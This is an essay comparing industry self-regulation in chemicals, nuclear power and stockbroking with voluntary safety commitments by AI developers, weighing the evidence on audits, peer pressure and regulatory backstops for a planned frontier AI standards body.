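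In October 1989 the main American trade association for chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how clean a company had to be. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of its waste, for example, but it set its own target and could start by saving office paper. Each year, the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

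King and Lenox followed 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants, but only 130 of them belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The plants reported their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company couldn't score well just because its plants were small or made a clean product.

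Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, by about 6% of a standard deviation a year, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record. That test could measure the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period.

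The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But after 1990, the average non-member's yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's grew by only about 2. King and Lenox note that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it, in which case comparing the two groups understates the programme's benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more cautiously, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them fewer easy improvements.

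King and Lenox think that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen" because it made all members look alike from outside. Also, the association's main goal was to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

### What changed with outside certification

In 2005 the programme began to require certificates from independent auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) tested the effect of this change by comparing emissions from members' plants and other chemical plants before and after 2005. If members' emissions fell from 100 to 80 while those of other plants fell from 100 to 82, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be a drop of 2, not 20. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also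 corrects for companies choosing whether to join. It found no clear effect on average emissions.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents either. This evidence is weaker because accidents are rare, so certification could have prevented a few without noticeably changing the totals.

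One likely reason for these results is that the certificate covers a company's management system. An auditor can honestly confirm that a plant has a plan, trained staff and a target even if its emissions have not fallen. An audit that only checks whether an AI developer followed its own framework has the same limit.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that about 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits, and it reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants. Emissions also fell at companies that never joined, so figures for members alone don't measure the programme's effect.

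### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every American nuclear company then faced stricter regulation and public opposition, whatever its own record. By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every operator of a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant might have ended the whole industry. The companies are also tied together financially, because federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now well over $100 million per reactor.

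About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies spend around two weeks watching how a plant runs. They then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential so that plant staff will talk openly about mistakes, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. A bad rating therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers who understand what it means.

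The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up INPO's peer pressure. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed it because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's management had failed, and the top executives left the following year.

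American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and no plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Both INPO and the NRC also overlooked a danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

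King and Lenox report that, according to Rees, INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Most of INPO's members sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so one company could show another how to prevent a fault without losing customers.

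### Stockbrokers and FINRA

Brokers compete directly for clients, so FINRA, their self-regulatory organisation, is a closer match for AI than INPO. Its powers come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and discipline their own members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the largest such association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

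The law makes almost every broker that deals with the public join. FINRA examines its members' books, and it can fine or suspend them, bar individuals from the business and expel firms. The SEC supervises it in several ways:

- FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and the SEC can change them itself.
- A broker can appeal to the SEC against a penalty.
- The SEC can punish FINRA for failing to enforce the rules, and can even revoke its registration.

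The best-known study of brokers' conduct, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers everyone who worked as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms, often with bad records of their own, hired many of them.

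FINRA had the power to bar these people, so the repeat offences suggest it was too lenient. But the researchers could count the offences only because brokers must report complaints and penalties to a public register that FINRA runs. Nobody can compile similar figures for AI developers. The study also can't show what brokers would have done without FINRA, because the law requires almost all of them to belong to it.

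In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use such power without government supervision. This limit arises because the law requires brokers to join FINRA. A voluntary AI body could expel a developer more freely, but the developer would lose much less by being expelled.

### How AI developers kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

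In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what their models can do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score each company on what it had made public.

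OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, each scored at least 60% and took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, these scores partly reflect how much companies disclosed. The commitments were also often worded vaguely, so people could disagree about what a company had promised. The scores don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company could earn points for something it had done before 2023. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and two years later outsiders still couldn't say with confidence which ones the companies had kept.

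At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The promise to publish was easy to check, and 12 companies had produced frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%.

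The companies had not agreed to those criteria in Seoul, so a low score did not mean that a company had broken its promise. It did show that a company could keep the promise to publish a framework by publishing a rather weak one. The promise to stop was more demanding and had less effect on what companies did later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Whether this broke the Seoul commitment is debatable, because each company sets its own thresholds. Even if it did, no other signatory could penalise Anthropic.

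Since then, lawmakers have made parts of these promises compulsory, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for a law requiring frontier developers operating there to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover.

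### Six conditions that may matter

King and Lenox suggest that a self-regulation programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", because members can penalise each other for commercial reasons. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes check compliance impartially and give members a forum for changing the rules. Lenox emphasises in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that one company's failure often harms the whole industry.

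The three industries and these arguments point to six conditions under which rules written by competitors can work. The table compares the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord with those conditions.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, regulation and liability | Weakly, since clients can switch brokers | Partly, since rivals may also gain customers | Partly, for the same reason |
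| Others can see a breach | Hardly, before 2005 | Yes, within the industry | Partly, through examinations and a public register | Unknown | Partly, through auditors; publication unclear |
| Power to expel or fine | Could expel but had not when King and Lenox wrote | No fines, but poor ratings can cost money | Yes, both | Unknown | None |
| Compulsory membership | Only within the trade association | In practice, through insurance | Yes, by law | No law requires it; membership rules undecided | No |
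| Public backstop | None for the codes | NRC | SEC | None planned | None with defined powers |
| Members are not direct rivals | No, many compete | Mostly met | No | No | No, most compete |

Companies that share a loss have a reason to create a joint body, but they don't always have a reason to obey it. Suppose 50 companies could each spend $5 million a year on precautions, and each company's precautions would prevent $50 million of damage to the industry's reputation, a loss all 50 would otherwise share equally. A company acting alone would spend $5 million to save itself $1 million, so it wouldn't take the precautions. If all 50 took them, each would spend $5 million and avoid $50 million of losses. Each company therefore wants the rule to bind the others but not itself.

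AI has an advantage here because it has few frontier developers. With only three companies, each would bear a third of the damage it caused, nearly $17 million, and would take the precautions without any rule. But a company would skip the precautions if they also delayed its product and lost it $20 million in sales to rivals. Competition can therefore cancel the benefit of having few companies, unless a rule makes the rivals wait too.

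The Standards Authority could make breaches easier to see if it tested models itself. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that its working group had not decided whether it would do so or how to divide the work with the government's own testing centre. The group wants the Authority to spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which would correct one fault of the 2023 commitments. The accord's outside auditors could also find breaches, but the White House didn't say in its description of the December meeting whether anyone outside a company will read their findings.

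According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Hassabis originally wanted his standards body to have the power to slow the industry down if necessary. Without that power or some other penalty, the planned Authority would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, even if it borrowed from FINRA's structure.

Joint rules may also leave out some developers. 李 reports that the founders don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Amodei accepts that joint promises are not enough, because one company can undo them by breaking its word. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) quotes him as writing that only a law can make every developer comply.

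The government could still help enforce the developers' rules. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. As in DeMarzo and colleagues' model of brokers, the threat of government action would improve enforcement only if the companies believed it.

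The founders can't stop being rivals, but they could let others make the decisions. The people they have considered as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. The working group had not approached everyone on its list, and nobody has published which decisions an adviser could make.

### How much three industries can show

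The table contains three established bodies, too few to separate the effects of six conditions that can be present or absent in 64 combinations. INPO and FINRA both have a public regulator behind them and members that can't easily leave, so their histories don't show which of the two matters more. They also pursue different aims, so a fall in reactor shutdowns can't be compared directly with a fall in fraud.

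The choice of cases can also mislead. INPO is famous partly because it appears to have worked, and other bodies with the same features may have failed and been forgotten. King and Lenox warn against drawing a general theory from Responsible Care, which is a single case even though it includes many plants.

EPA (2016) describes the evidence on voluntary American environmental programmes as mixed, and notes that researchers have tested only a few of them. One programme asked companies to make large cuts in certain toxic chemicals. An early study found that participants cut their emissions more than other companies did, but later work by Vidovic and Khanna cast doubt on this. The EPA also points out that all such comparisons can miss the effect of a threatened law, because companies outside the programme fear the law too and may clean up as much as participants do.

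The change to Responsible Care in 2005 is more informative than a comparison between industries, because one condition changed while most others stayed the same. It suggests that outside checks of procedures achieve little by themselves when a bad result has few consequences, which is a reason to doubt that the accord's auditors will be enough on their own. The change does not show that auditors backed by a public regulator would succeed, because no comparable test has added a regulator to an existing programme without changing anything else.
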